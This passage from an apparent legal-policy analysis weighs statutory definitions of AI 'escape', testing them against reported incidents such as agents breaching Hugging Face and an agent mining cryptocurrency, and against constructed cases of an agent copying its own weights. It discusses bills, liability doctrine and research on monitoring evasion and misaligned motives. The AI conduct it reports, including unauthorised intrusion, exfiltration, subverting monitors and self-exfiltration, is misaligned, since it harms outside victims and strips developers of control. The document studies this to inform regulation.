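The strongest objection to a definition based on weights is that, on the published evidence, it would have missed every real incident in cases A to D.

In case A, OpenAI lists credentials, private data and four code repositories among the things agents took from Hugging Face, and a signing key among the things they sent out of OpenAI's systems. It does not list weights. One of the bigger files they took was 731 megabytes, and even the 4-bit copy in the earlier example would be more than 80 times larger. In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still called the breach the most severe activity of its kind that the company had found. That description would be strange if OpenAI had since discovered that weights were taken. There is less outside evidence. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate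 its key findings, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the three outside investigators, said in August that their work did not cover the extent of the security compromise.

Anthropic has not reported that any weights were moved in case B, and found that the models pursued only the exercise. The weights in case C were out of reach. Case D is the least certain, because the agent opened a connection that could have carried files, but the developers don't mention any copying in their short account.

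*Signals in the Noise* argues that weight exfiltration is becoming a less central concern because AI systems increasingly rely on doing more computation on each problem. Stolen weights are therefore less useful without a great deal of hardware, and an agent with access to a commercial AI service can do much of the same harm without taking any weights. The agents in cases A and B fit this description well, since they attacked other companies without moving their own weights.

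But a provider can cut off access to its service, and it can't do that to a copy of the weights held elsewhere. OpenAI ended case A by shutting down its own machines, which would not have stopped a copy in a stranger's data centre. A definition can be useful even if no incident has yet met it, as with laws on nuclear accidents. The lack of incidents so far is a good reason to use other definitions alongside this one, but only a weak reason to leave it out.

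Because copying the weights is rare and very hard to reverse, the definition can support duties that would be excessive for most escapes. The law could require notice within hours, a search for further copies, and warnings to cloud companies that might be hosting one. Requiring all this whenever an agent reached a forbidden website would be wasteful, and developers would soon find ways to avoid it.

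### A clause and the eight cases

A fuller version might read:

> (1) A model's weights have escaped when a usable copy exists in a place where the developer lacks the means to block its use and delete it. (2) A copy is usable if whoever holds it could run the model, or a version with substantially the same capabilities, whether the copy arrived in one transfer or several, and whether or not anyone has compressed or fine-tuned it. (3) The escape is self-exfiltration if an AI system made the copy without a person's instruction, and weight theft if a person took the copy or ordered an AI system to take it. (4) This section does not apply to weights the developer has published, or to a copy that a person entitled to release the weights has supplied to someone else.

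Paragraph 3 also applies when an AI system copies out another model's weights. An accidental leak by an employee is an escape under paragraph 1, but it is neither theft nor self-exfiltration.

| Case | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A. OpenAI and Hugging Face | Not an escape | The agents took data, code and credentials, but no weights as far as is known |
| B. Anthropic's four incidents | Not an escape | The models entered outside systems without moving any weights, as far as is known |
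| C. Mythos Preview's email | Not an escape | The weights were on a separate system |
| D. ROME | Not an escape | The developers report an outside connection but no copying |
| E. Self-exfiltration | Escape (self-exfiltration) | The agent put a complete copy on a server the developer could not shut down |
| F. Theft | Escape (weight theft) | A person put a complete copy on a private server |
| G. Unapproved internal copy | Not an escape | The copy was on the developer's own machines, where it could be deleted |
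| H. Instructed backup | Not an escape | The developer held the keys and could delete the backup |

This definition has the worst coverage of the candidates so far. It includes only two of the eight cases, both constructed, and misses the unmonitored copy in case G, which could do serious harm without leaving the building. It is also the most precise candidate so far, because it clearly excludes ordinary disobedience, web browsing and routine maintenance, and developers can tell in advance what they have to prevent.

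Copying can be proved in most cases, though less easily than supporters of this definition might expect. A log can record that 61 gigabytes went to an unknown address, but not what the file contained if the sender encrypted it. The regulator would then have to combine the amount of data with evidence of who had opened the weights. Proving that a copy is gone is much harder, so the developer's duties should continue until it can account for every copy it knows about and has searched properly for others.

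A company would also struggle to evade the definition by changing its paperwork, because the definition depends on whose server holds the weights. The likely evasions are keeping poor logs, so that nobody can establish what left the company's servers, and claiming control over a copy through a contract that gives the company no practical means of deleting it. A duty to log large outgoing transfers would address the first, and the wording of paragraph 1 would address the second.

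## Definitions built on lost control, unintended goals or harm

The definitions so far depend on what an AI system did or where its weights went. A legislature could look instead at the situation that results:

> An AI system escapes when its developer no longer controls it.

Control might mean that the system pursues the goals its developer gave it, that the developer can switch it off, or only that nobody gets hurt. The July FRONTIER Act doesn't define "loss of control", which leaves open which of these meanings applies. The AI Kill Switch Act's definition depends mainly on goals.

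### The Kill Switch Act's definition

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), sponsored by Rep. Ted Lieu, covers AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power. Large AI companies would have to keep the ability to shut these systems down, report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it, and obey emergency orders from the Secretary of Homeland Security after one. One kind of covered incident is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal "that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". After the words "including with respect to any of the following", the bill gives four examples:

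- The system behaves contrary to instructions in a context relating to critical infrastructure or "another high-stakes context".
- It alters operational rules or safety restrictions without authorization.
- It subverts a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It gains access to its own weights without authorization.

The natural reading is that these are examples of pursuing an unintended goal, so none of them counts alone. On that reading, an agent that disables a monitor because it is slowing down its assigned work has not caused a loss-of-control scenario, since it is still pursuing the goal its developer intended. The 2025 Senate bill's definition, quoted in full in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), lists several of the same events but joins them with "or", so any one of them is enough.

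Other parts of the Kill Switch Act support the narrower reading, although a regulator could reply that Congress would not list four events that added nothing. Interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction and concealing a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism are separate kinds of covered incident, and neither requires an unintended goal. Both clauses would be largely unnecessary if subverting such a mechanism already counted on its own.

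No separate clause covers altered safety restrictions or access to weights, so a regulator would have to prove a goal in both situations. The example about weights covers only unauthorized access, so it misses case E, where the agent was allowed to read the weights but not to move them. It also misses a system that takes a different model's weights. The drafters could fix these problems by referring to "accessing, copying or moving the weights of any covered technology" and by stating that each listed event counts regardless of the system's goal.

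The words "developer or operator" cause a different problem because they leave out the user. If a criminal uses a chatbot to help commit fraud, the chatbot is pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Read literally, the bill would treat ordinary misuse as loss of control.

The bill may also miss models that nobody outside the company can use. It applies to a company that makes "such technology" available to third parties and earns at least $500 million a year from it. OpenAI could argue that this excludes the internal research model in case A.

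### Proving a goal

The agents in case A were trying to retrieve a hidden string, as OpenAI had told them to. OpenAI could say that it intended the goal but not the method. A regulator could answer that breaking into Hugging Face became a goal in its own right. Both descriptions are accurate, because any long task involves intermediate goals, and the bill doesn't specify which of them count.

Evidence of an agent's goal is also poor. An agent may state a goal in its written reasoning, but Anthropic relied on such reasoning for its account of what Mythos 5 believed in case B and had to withdraw that account. A court could instead infer the goal from conduct, as courts do with people. This works fairly well in case D, because mining cryptocurrency served no assigned task, but it works badly when the forbidden act also helps with the assigned task, as in case A.

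Inferring goals from conduct can also make the definition far too broad. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses behavioural tests to measure five "misaligned motives", including power-seeking and sycophancy (seeking a person's approval at the expense of truth or safety). Sycophancy is a reasonable subject for research, but a statute that treated it as an unintended goal might require an incident report when a chatbot praised a bad poem.

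Most ordinary errors would not qualify because they involve no new goal. If Replit's coding agent was trying to repair the software when it deleted records during the code freeze, it made a bad mistake while pursuing an intended goal. The deletion would then count only if the bill's "high-stakes" example applied even without a new goal and a live business database was a high-stakes context, a term the bill does not define.

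A definition that excludes errors omits many trivial events but also some serious ones. The Morris worm had no goals, yet it spread faster than its author could stop it. Stix and colleagues expect such "pure malfunctions" to remain possible even if researchers learn to give AI systems exactly the goals they intend. A definition that depends on goals would exclude these malfunctions, even ones that were hard to stop.

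### Being unable to stop the system

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe loss of control as a state in which the human operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes. A statute needs a narrower definition, since no company can reverse every unwanted outcome. It could define loss of control as the developer's inability to find and shut down every running copy of the model. That definition would cover a runaway malfunction, because it doesn't depend on the system's goals.

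The Kill Switch Act would require a company to maintain the technical capability to stop running a model, cut off users and shut the model down, but losing that capability is not itself a covered incident. In case F, the developer can't shut down the thief's copy, so it might be in breach of its duty to maintain the capability but have no covered incident to report.

Drafters can't simply borrow a definition of "loss of control" from another industry. Stix and colleagues found that the term has several meanings even within single fields. In aviation it can refer to an aircraft leaving its intended flight path, and in the nuclear industry to a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source. The missing source is the better comparison for a copied model, because the owner has to worry about the loss before anyone is hurt.

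#### Degrees of lost control

Stix and colleagues propose grading loss of control by severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Persistence has two parts: stopping the AI system from doing more, and stopping the harmful process it has already started. They distinguish three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
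- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

The taxonomy helps explain why people so often disagree about loss of control. On the known facts, the Hugging Face breach was a deviation, although many people would call it a loss of control. The two parts of persistence also match the difference between stopping a model and stopping a script it left behind.

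The boundaries between the degrees are less useful to a court. Stix and colleagues searched 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic impact. They used that one estimate for both severity and persistence. This is understandable because the scenarios contain so little information about persistence, but it leaves no obvious place for case E. Until somebody uses the copied weights, the economic damage may be close to zero, yet the copy may be impossible to recover. A law on self-exfiltration most needs to cover that combination of low damage and high persistence. The estimates for the 12 scenarios range from $30 billion to $550 trillion, far above the damage in any of the real cases. Stix and colleagues also warn readers not to treat the boundaries as exact.

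#### A score for loss of control

Huang and colleagues score each model on misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion, using the last to measure weakened control. They base the scores on 29 sets of tests and multiply the three together because they treat danger as requiring all three at once. A model with a very low score on any one therefore gets a low overall score.

They then compared the total scores of 13 models with how often the models failed in 400 simulated cases. A model failed if it completed a harmful objective and a monitoring model missed it. The correlation between total score and failure rate was 0.84 for each model's average and 0.57 for individual model-scenario pairs, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Squaring these figures shows that the score accounts for about 71% of the variation across models but only about 32% across the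 pairs.

This is a promising result for anyone deciding which models need closer supervision. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, for example, but Gemini failed more often, a difference that a regulator could not have seen from capability scores alone. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to monitoring evasion.

The score can't serve as a legal definition of escape, mainly because it describes a model's tendencies, and a statute has to identify an event. A model with a high score may never escape, and a thief can take the weights of a model with a low one. The score also has no cutoff at which control is lost, and multiplication makes one hard to defend, because scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 give the same product as three scores of 0.4. The first model is highly capable and has strong misaligned motives, but monitors nearly always catch it, while the second is moderate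 on all three. A legislature might well want different rules for them.

The evidence also comes from simulations that Huang and colleagues built from the same three factors as the score, with GPT-4.1 as the monitor. The correlation may be weaker for other kinds of failure or with a better monitor. If a legal duty depended on the score, developers would have a reason to train their models on the tests. Targeted training did reduce failures in the experiments, but a regulator would struggle to tell real improvement from familiarity with the tests.

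### How much harm is enough

Legislators can avoid arguments about goals and control by requiring a measurable amount of damage. SB 53 does this in its clause on catastrophic harm. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress has the same thresholds, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Kill Switch Act sets a lower threshold for unintended conduct.

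| Text | People | Money | Actual harm or risk | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | Actual harm | Report to the state |
| Anthropic's draft bill | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage | Foreseeable and imminent risk | A court may block the model |
| Kill Switch Act | At least 10 killed | At least $100 million in economic damages | Actual harm | Report and possible emergency order |

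The Kill Switch Act's threshold is lower than SB 53's in some respects, but its casualty count includes only deaths. If an AI system seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody, the event would meet SB 53's threshold but would meet the Kill Switch Act's only if economic damages reached $100 million. However, "economic damages" can include lost business and the cost of an investigation, which may not count as property damage under SB 53.

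The numerical thresholds are political compromises. A California Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 gave the threshold as more than 100 people. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the company's draft by noting that its threshold came directly from California law, but added that the threshold should probably be re-evaluated. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that complaints about high thresholds had always been valid, and that concrete examples like the Hugging Face breach had changed the balance of power.

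Both dollar figures have a precedent in a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, which Stix and colleagues cite. It set thresholds of $100 million for hazards such as hurricanes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and $1 billion for cyberattacks on data. But that assessment was meant to identify the greatest threats to the nation's security. A reporting law has to collect information about much smaller events, so that a regulator can notice a pattern before one of them becomes a disaster.

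#### Provable but late

The argument for a harm threshold is that courts know how to apply one. They can count deaths and add up repair costs without interpreting a model's reasoning. Developers could not claim they had no warning that killing ten people was serious, and the threshold excludes minor failures, such as a chatbot ignoring a word limit.

Proving the damage takes longer than this suggests, however. In case A, OpenAI would have to ask Hugging Face what the breach cost. A developer with 15 days to report may not know whether the damage was $80 million or $120 million. It may also dispute how much of the damage its model caused, particularly if the victim had left a password exposed.

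The delay matters most in case E. As with the injury condition in the state laws, the developer would have nothing to report until somebody had used the copied weights to cause harm. Huang and colleagues argue more generally that loss of control is fully observable only after the fact, when it may be too late to prevent the damage.

Harm also depends heavily on what an agent happens to find, and the EU's definition of a serious incident has the same weakness. None of the eight cases reaches either threshold on the known facts, so a definition based on these thresholds would have produced no reports from the incidents of 2026.

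Anthropic's draft is meant to allow earlier action by using imminent risk as the test, but this means the government would have to prove a prediction. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and show a foreseeable and imminent risk of mass harm from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An escape alone would not be enough. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department, and would have to consider the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

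Cimino says the bar can't be so high that the government never uses the power when it's needed. By that standard, the draft looks too demanding for case E, where the developer doesn't know who has the copy or what they plan to do with it. Hashim credits the draft with ways to handle containment failures. Those would suit case E better than the blocking power, since a court order against the developer could not switch off a copy on a stranger's server.

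Harm is therefore better used to decide how severe the consequences of an escape should be than to decide whether one happened.

### A clause for copies nobody can stop

Of the three ideas, the inability to stop a model is the most promising basis for a definition. A clause might read:

> (1) A developer has lost control of an AI model when a copy of the model has run for more than 24 hours and the developer either (a) lacks the technical means to shut it down, or (b) neither approved the copy nor knows that it is running.
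>
> (2) If a usable copy of the weights is in a place the developer cannot reach, that copy is presumed to be running.
>
> (3) Paragraph (1)(a) also applies to a program the model left on another computer, if the program keeps acting after the developer has shut the model down.
>
> (4) The loss of control ends when the developer has stopped every copy and program it knows of and searched thoroughly for others.
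>
> (5) This section does not apply to copies the developer has published or supplied to someone else.

The presumption in paragraph 2 is necessary because the developer can't see what happens on a stranger's machine. The 24-hour waiting period is a compromise. A shorter one would catch ordinary faults, such as a slow server, but in Palisade's replication experiment, copies of a model spread through three more countries in under three hours. A legislature might therefore reasonably drop the waiting period for copies outside the developer's network.

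The table compares this clause with the Kill Switch Act's test of an unintended goal, interpreted to mean that its four examples don't count on their own. The comparison doesn't apply that bill's exclusion for testing, which would remove several of the cases.

| Case | Unintended goal | Unable to stop | Reason for the result in the third column |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. OpenAI and Hugging Face | Unclear | Control not lost, as far as is known | OpenAI was running the models itself and could shut them down |
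| B. Anthropic's four incidents | No | Unclear | Anthropic could stop the models, but the malicious package may have kept running on other systems |
| C. Mythos Preview's email | Exit: no. Posts: unclear | Control not lost | The model stayed on machines Anthropic controlled |
| D. ROME | Probably yes | Control not lost, as far as is known | The developers could stop the agent and the mining |
| E. Self-exfiltration | Unclear | Control lost | The copy is out of reach, and the law presumes that it is running |
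| F. Theft | No | Control lost | The same applies to the thief's copy |
| G. Unapproved internal copy | Unclear | Control lost, if nobody noticed for 24 hours | Nobody approved the copy or knew about it |
| H. Instructed backup | No | Control not lost | The developer holds the keys and can delete the backup |

Under the goal test, none of the cases is clearly an escape, and only case D is probably one. Even case E is unclear, because the agent might have copied the weights to test its faster software on another machine. A developer would be just as worried about the copy if that were the reason.

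The clause for copies nobody can stop has moderate coverage. It includes cases E, F and G, and it covers G without requiring proof that the agent broke a rule. But it misses the Hugging Face breach, which did more real damage than any of the constructed cases. The clause doesn't apply when the developer has a working off switch but doesn't know there is a reason to use it, even if the agent attacks another company for days.

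The definition covers few cases that it shouldn't. It excludes disobedience and routine backups, and the word "approved" protects a developer whose engineer forgets to turn off an authorized experiment.

The clause is easiest to prove inside a developer's own data centre, where a regulator can compare a list of approved copies with the programs running and ask the developer to demonstrate a shutdown. Outside the data centre, the regulator has to rely on the presumption in paragraph 2 and on the quality of the developer's search.

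A company might try to evade the clause by approving a rogue copy after discovering it, so approvals would need reliable dates. Paragraph 1(b) covers unapproved copies that nobody knows about, so ignorance would not help the company. The company would therefore have a good reason to keep an accurate list of what it is running.

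## Whose act and whose intent

A court can't fine an AI model or send it to prison, so any penalty or damages award has to fall on a person or a company, whichever definition of escape a legislature chooses. Most serious crimes also require proof of what the defendant knew or wanted. In the incidents of 2026, the agents chose to break in, and nobody has shown that a human wanted them to.

### What the CFAA requires

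The CFAA's main access offence applies only to intentional access. Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to show that the defendant knew, at the time of access, the facts that made it unauthorized (Johnson 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

That is a serious obstacle in case A. An internal OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet in late May, and some courts, following *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), let prosecutors combine what different employees knew. But OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack only on 20 July, a week after the intrusion. On the published evidence, even the employees' combined knowledge did not include the agents' role in the attack when it happened. In case B, Anthropic thought its exercises were closed. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson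 that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the present statute.

Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) points to willful blindness as a way around the problem, since it can substitute for knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that willful blindness requires a defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. OpenAI did not run its reasoning monitors on these tests, but a prosecutor would have to show that it left them off to avoid discovering break-ins, and nobody has published evidence of that.

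Alston & Bird also distinguish three situations. If a user orders an agent to hack, the user has committed an ordinary crime with a new tool. If the user gives a capable agent vague instructions, the result may depend on how foreseeable the intrusion was. The hardest situation to prosecute is one in which neither the developer nor the operator anticipated what the agent did. Ignored warnings and disabled safety controls would help the prosecutor in that situation, and case A has some of both. But foreseeability mainly belongs to the law of negligence, and someone who could have foreseen a harm did not necessarily intend it.

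*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) relies instead on section 1030(a)(5)(B) of the CFAA, which covers a person who "recklessly causes damage". It suggests that a company might be reckless if it turned off a capable model's safeguards and left it with a restricted route to the internet. However, the offence also requires the person to have accessed the computer intentionally and without authorization, and recklessness is enough only for the damage. The section therefore suits a hacker who crashes a server by accident better than a company that never meant to enter the server.

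A legislature could fix this by applying recklessness to the access itself, for example by punishing a person who "recklessly causes an AI system to access a computer without authorization". Senator Josh Hawley has announced a similar bill. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), it would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

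Recklessness normally means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision to reduce a safeguard, since a written risk analysis can be a good defence. The analysis can also be good evidence for the prosecution, because it proves that the company knew about the risk.

### The Morris comparison

Cohen and colleagues also cite *Morris*, in which a worm spread between computers without further direction from its author, Morris. A prosecutor could argue that a developer who launches a capable agent has done something similar. Morris argued that the government had to prove he meant to cause damage, but the court held that the word "intentionally" applied only to accessing the computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a federal court in Georgia similarly let a claim proceed over a carmaker's remote software update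 that had allegedly caused unintended damage.

The objection to this comparison is that both defendants meant to access the systems. Morris wrote his worm to enter other people's machines, and Porsche meant to send its update to the car. OpenAI, by contrast, told its agents to use only the intended flaw and gave them no direct internet connection. The comparison would be much stronger against a developer that sent an agent onto the internet to break into whatever it could find. It would also be stronger against a company that discovered its agents inside someone else's systems and left them running.

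The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity's shopping assistant doesn't remove this difficulty. If an agent is only a tool, some person must be using it, and OpenAI is the obvious candidate in case A because no customer was involved. But a court that treated the intrusion as OpenAI's act would still need evidence of OpenAI's intent. A new statute should therefore specify whether the defendant must have intended to start the system, to enter the other computer, or to cause the damage.

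### Executive Order 14409 and its aftermath

Executive Order 14409, which told federal prosecutors in June to prioritise AI-enabled intrusions, predates the Hugging Face breach. Section 4 of the order (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) covers the CFAA and the federal laws on identity fraud and wire fraud. Its targets include anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization".

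"Illegally" depends on some other law already making the access a crime, and "utilizes AI to" suggests a person with a purpose. The wording clearly covers a thief who sends an agent to steal passwords, but it may not cover a developer whose test goes wrong. A president can't change the elements of a crime by executive order, so Cohen and colleagues go too far in suggesting that companies may now face exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. Alston & Bird are right that the order creates no new cause of action and does not expand the CFAA, though it makes an investigation more likely.

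Johnson's survey in early October still treated charges against the AI companies as hypothetical. Hugging Face's chief executive said he had no plans to sue OpenAI, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. The most pointed official response came on 9 October, when the president's Super Intelligence Force warned developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" but did not specify the consequences.

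Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, think existing liability laws would work better than new rules. This position is weak for the CFAA but more plausible for civil law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices could both support civil cases against AI companies.

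### Attributing the agent's conduct

The simplest drafting choice is to treat the agent's act as the operator's. A similar legal rule, respondeat superior, already makes employers liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work.

California took a smaller step with AB 316. As Alston & Bird explain, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system generally can't avoid civil liability solely by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The defendant can still argue that its own conduct did not cause the injury or that others share the blame. The victim also still needs a legal claim to bring, since AB 316 only limits a defense.

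A clause that attributes everything the system did to the developer, unless an outsider had taken control of the system, would work better than an exact copy of the employment rule. Courts usually excuse an employer when an employee was pursuing some purpose of their own. The mining in case D served no assigned task, so a developer could argue that it fell outside the agent's "employment". That defence would become stronger the further the agent strayed from its assigned work.

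The statute also has to name one defendant whom the victim can find. Several companies may share responsibility. Meta, for example, blamed its model's unexpected internet access on a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside company that runs cybersecurity tests. The most practical choice is whoever was running the system, who would have a right to recover part of the cost from a contractor or developer at fault. A victim can often trace an intrusion to an account or machine, but can't be expected to know who configured the sandbox.

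Attributing an AI agent's act to a person or company works well for civil claims. In a criminal case, it establishes the act but not the intent, and it would be unfair to jail an engineer based on the agent's apparent intent.

### Comparing the agent with a human

At the same Senate hearing, Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on case A. Johnson quotes Ohm's conclusion that the result "would read like a criminal indictment". SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk uses the same comparison to human conduct for murder, assault, extortion and theft, but not for cyberattacks.

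The comparison still depends on intent, because theft and murder do. Someone who takes the wrong coat from a restaurant by mistake is not a thief, so a court would have to decide what the imaginary human believed. In case A, a human tester who had noted that only the target server was authorized would have little defence. In case B, a tester who had been told there was no internet access might have a good one, at least until it became obvious that the target was real. The result would again depend on what Claude believed, and Anthropic changed its mind about that.

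A legislature could instead base the test on what a reasonable person would have concluded from the prompt and everything the agent had seen. A court could apply that test using the logs. But a person who should have known, but didn't, is only negligent, so this test suits a reporting duty or a civil claim, not a crime that requires intent.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* raises the further difficulty that agents can do things no human could. About 700 agents joined the attack in case A, so a court would have to decide whether to imagine one intruder or 700 conspirators. The comparison with a human also fails for a law that only an AI system could break. A human has no weights to copy, so self-exfiltration has no exact human equivalent. A clause on copying any model's weights avoids this problem, because an employee who did what the agent did in case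 E would probably be stealing trade secrets. An employee who did what the agent did in case G would have broken a workplace rule but probably committed no crime.

### Duties on the AI itself

A more radical choice is to place legal duties directly on AI agents. *Law-Following AI* proposes treating them as "legal actors", with duties but no rights, and requiring developers to design them to obey important laws. The main worry is "AI henchmen", agents that loyally serve a person or government and break the law whenever it helps and they expect to get away with it.

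The Institute for Law & AI distinguishes two meanings of the claim that an AI system broke the law. On the "fictive" approach, the claim means that a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. On the "actual" approach, the agent has a legal duty of its own, so the claim is literally true. The institute prefers the actual approach because courts could develop rules suited to AI, such as rules for when several copies of a model count as one actor. It also points out that an employer is liable under respondeat superior only if the employee has committed a wrong, which an agent with no legal duties can't do.

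A legislature can solve this problem in existing doctrine more simply by making the operator liable for an event that the statute describes. Similarly, dog owners pay for bites even though dogs have no legal duties.

The proposal also suits henchmen, which break the law for their principals, better than escaping agents, which defy theirs. Some agents in case A recognised that they had no authorization and went ahead anyway, so another rule addressed to them might have made no difference. The proposal is more useful where it puts a burden on humans. *Law-Following AI* suggests that anyone who wants to deploy an agent in a high-stakes setting should first have to show that it follows the law. A regulator could require this for computer-crime law without deciding whether an agent can have duties.

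### Negligence

Legislators can also drop the intent requirement. In a negligence claim, the victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm and that this failure caused the loss. Hugging Face would have strong evidence, including the June security alert and the monitors that OpenAI did not run. Each new incident also makes the next one easier to foresee.

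Few precedents establish how careful an AI company has to be, however, and American courts often refuse negligence damages for purely financial losses, which make up much of the harm from a data breach. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* also questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk. If a developer took every reasonable precaution and its agent still broke into another company, the developer would owe nothing and the other company would bear the loss.

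The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would classify AI systems as products (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). But product liability law has a different gap, because it mainly covers things that companies put on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release one of the models in case A. European lawmakers face a similar question. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a debate, following the withdrawal of the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, over who is responsible for harm during testing and before commercial deployment.

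### Strict liability for things that escape

In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords held a mill owner liable for a dangerous escape of water even though he had been careful. John Rylands had hired contractors to build a reservoir. They came across old mine shafts under the site, which Rylands had not known about, and failed to seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, water ran through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Justice Blackburn had explained in the court below that a person who keeps something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" does so "at his peril". The Lords limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land, and later courts excused defendants when a stranger had caused the escape.

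Courts then had to decide what an escape was. In *Read v. J. Lyons* (1947), an explosion in a munitions factory injured an inspector. She lost because nothing dangerous had left the premises the company controlled. By the same reasoning, the unmonitored copy in case G would not count as an escape. In *Stannard v. Gore* (2012), a fire spread from a tyre business to the property next door. The Court of Appeal held that *Rylands* did not apply, because the fire had escaped but the tyres had not. OpenAI's lawyers could make a similar argument about case A, where the weights stayed in place and only commands went out. A statute that borrows the *Rylands* rule should cover both cases A and G.

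American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, such an activity must be uncommon and create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful. Testing an AI model's hacking ability with the filters off is uncommon, but the known harm from it has not been physical.

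The rules on animals are a closer match, because an animal, unlike water, acts on its own. These rules don't require proof of what the animal intended. A person who keeps a tiger must pay for the injuries it causes, however strong the cage. Under the traditional rule, a dog's owner is strictly liable only if the owner knew or had reason to know the dog was unusually dangerous.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who spoke to Johnson, argued that only the first company to suffer such an incident could plead ignorance, and that later ones should count as "knowing". This is doubtful under the CFAA, because knowing that agents sometimes break into computers is different from knowing that one is doing so now. The argument fits the animal rule better, because that rule requires only knowledge of the dangerous tendency. A legislature could treat an ordinary customer-service agent like a dog, and a model undergoing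 tests of its hacking ability like a tiger.

The SAFE AI Act draft could extend this approach to financial harm by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. In November the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs presented the proposal as an outline with civil penalties for violations. The final wording should state whether a developer that took reasonable care is still liable. The word "unintended" is also a problem, because a company that deliberately sent an agent to attack a rival could argue that the clause did not apply. Other laws would cover that attack, but the victim would not have to dispute this point if the clause applied "whether or not anyone intended the action."

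Other proposals for strict liability are narrower. According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Ohm recommended it for serious physical injury or death. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, would apply it to catastrophic harm. Neither would have helped Hugging Face. Strict liability is also a weaker deterrent when reserved for catastrophes, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns. The threat of damages should work better for middle-sized harms such as those in case A.

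The table compares the developer's position under the CFAA with its position under two civil rules. The last column assumes a statute that covers financial losses and applies only when an outsider suffers harm.

| Case | Crime under the present CFAA | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. OpenAI and Hugging Face | Unlikely; no known intent to enter | Strong claim | Liable |
| B. Anthropic's four incidents | Unlikely; Anthropic thought the tests were closed | Strong claim | Liable |
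| C. Mythos Preview's email | No | No known harm | Not liable |
| D. ROME | Unlikely; nobody asked for the connection or the mining | No known outside victim | Not liable |
| E. Self-exfiltration | Unlikely; the developer forbade the copying | Depends on the quality of the safeguards | Liable if the copy harms an outsider |
| F. Theft | The thief is guilty, not the developer | Depends on the quality of the safeguards | Unclear; *Rylands* excuses acts of strangers |
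| G. Unapproved internal copy | No | No harm yet | Not liable yet |
| H. Instructed backup | No | No | Not liable |

Strict liability gives developers a reason to keep quiet about an escape that nobody has traced to them. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) discusses an opposite approach, in which companies receive immunity in return for outside audits and disclosure. Full immunity would leave victims to pay for harm caused by somebody else's agent. A smaller incentive would reduce the fine, but not the damages, for a developer that promptly reports an escape.

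### Published weights

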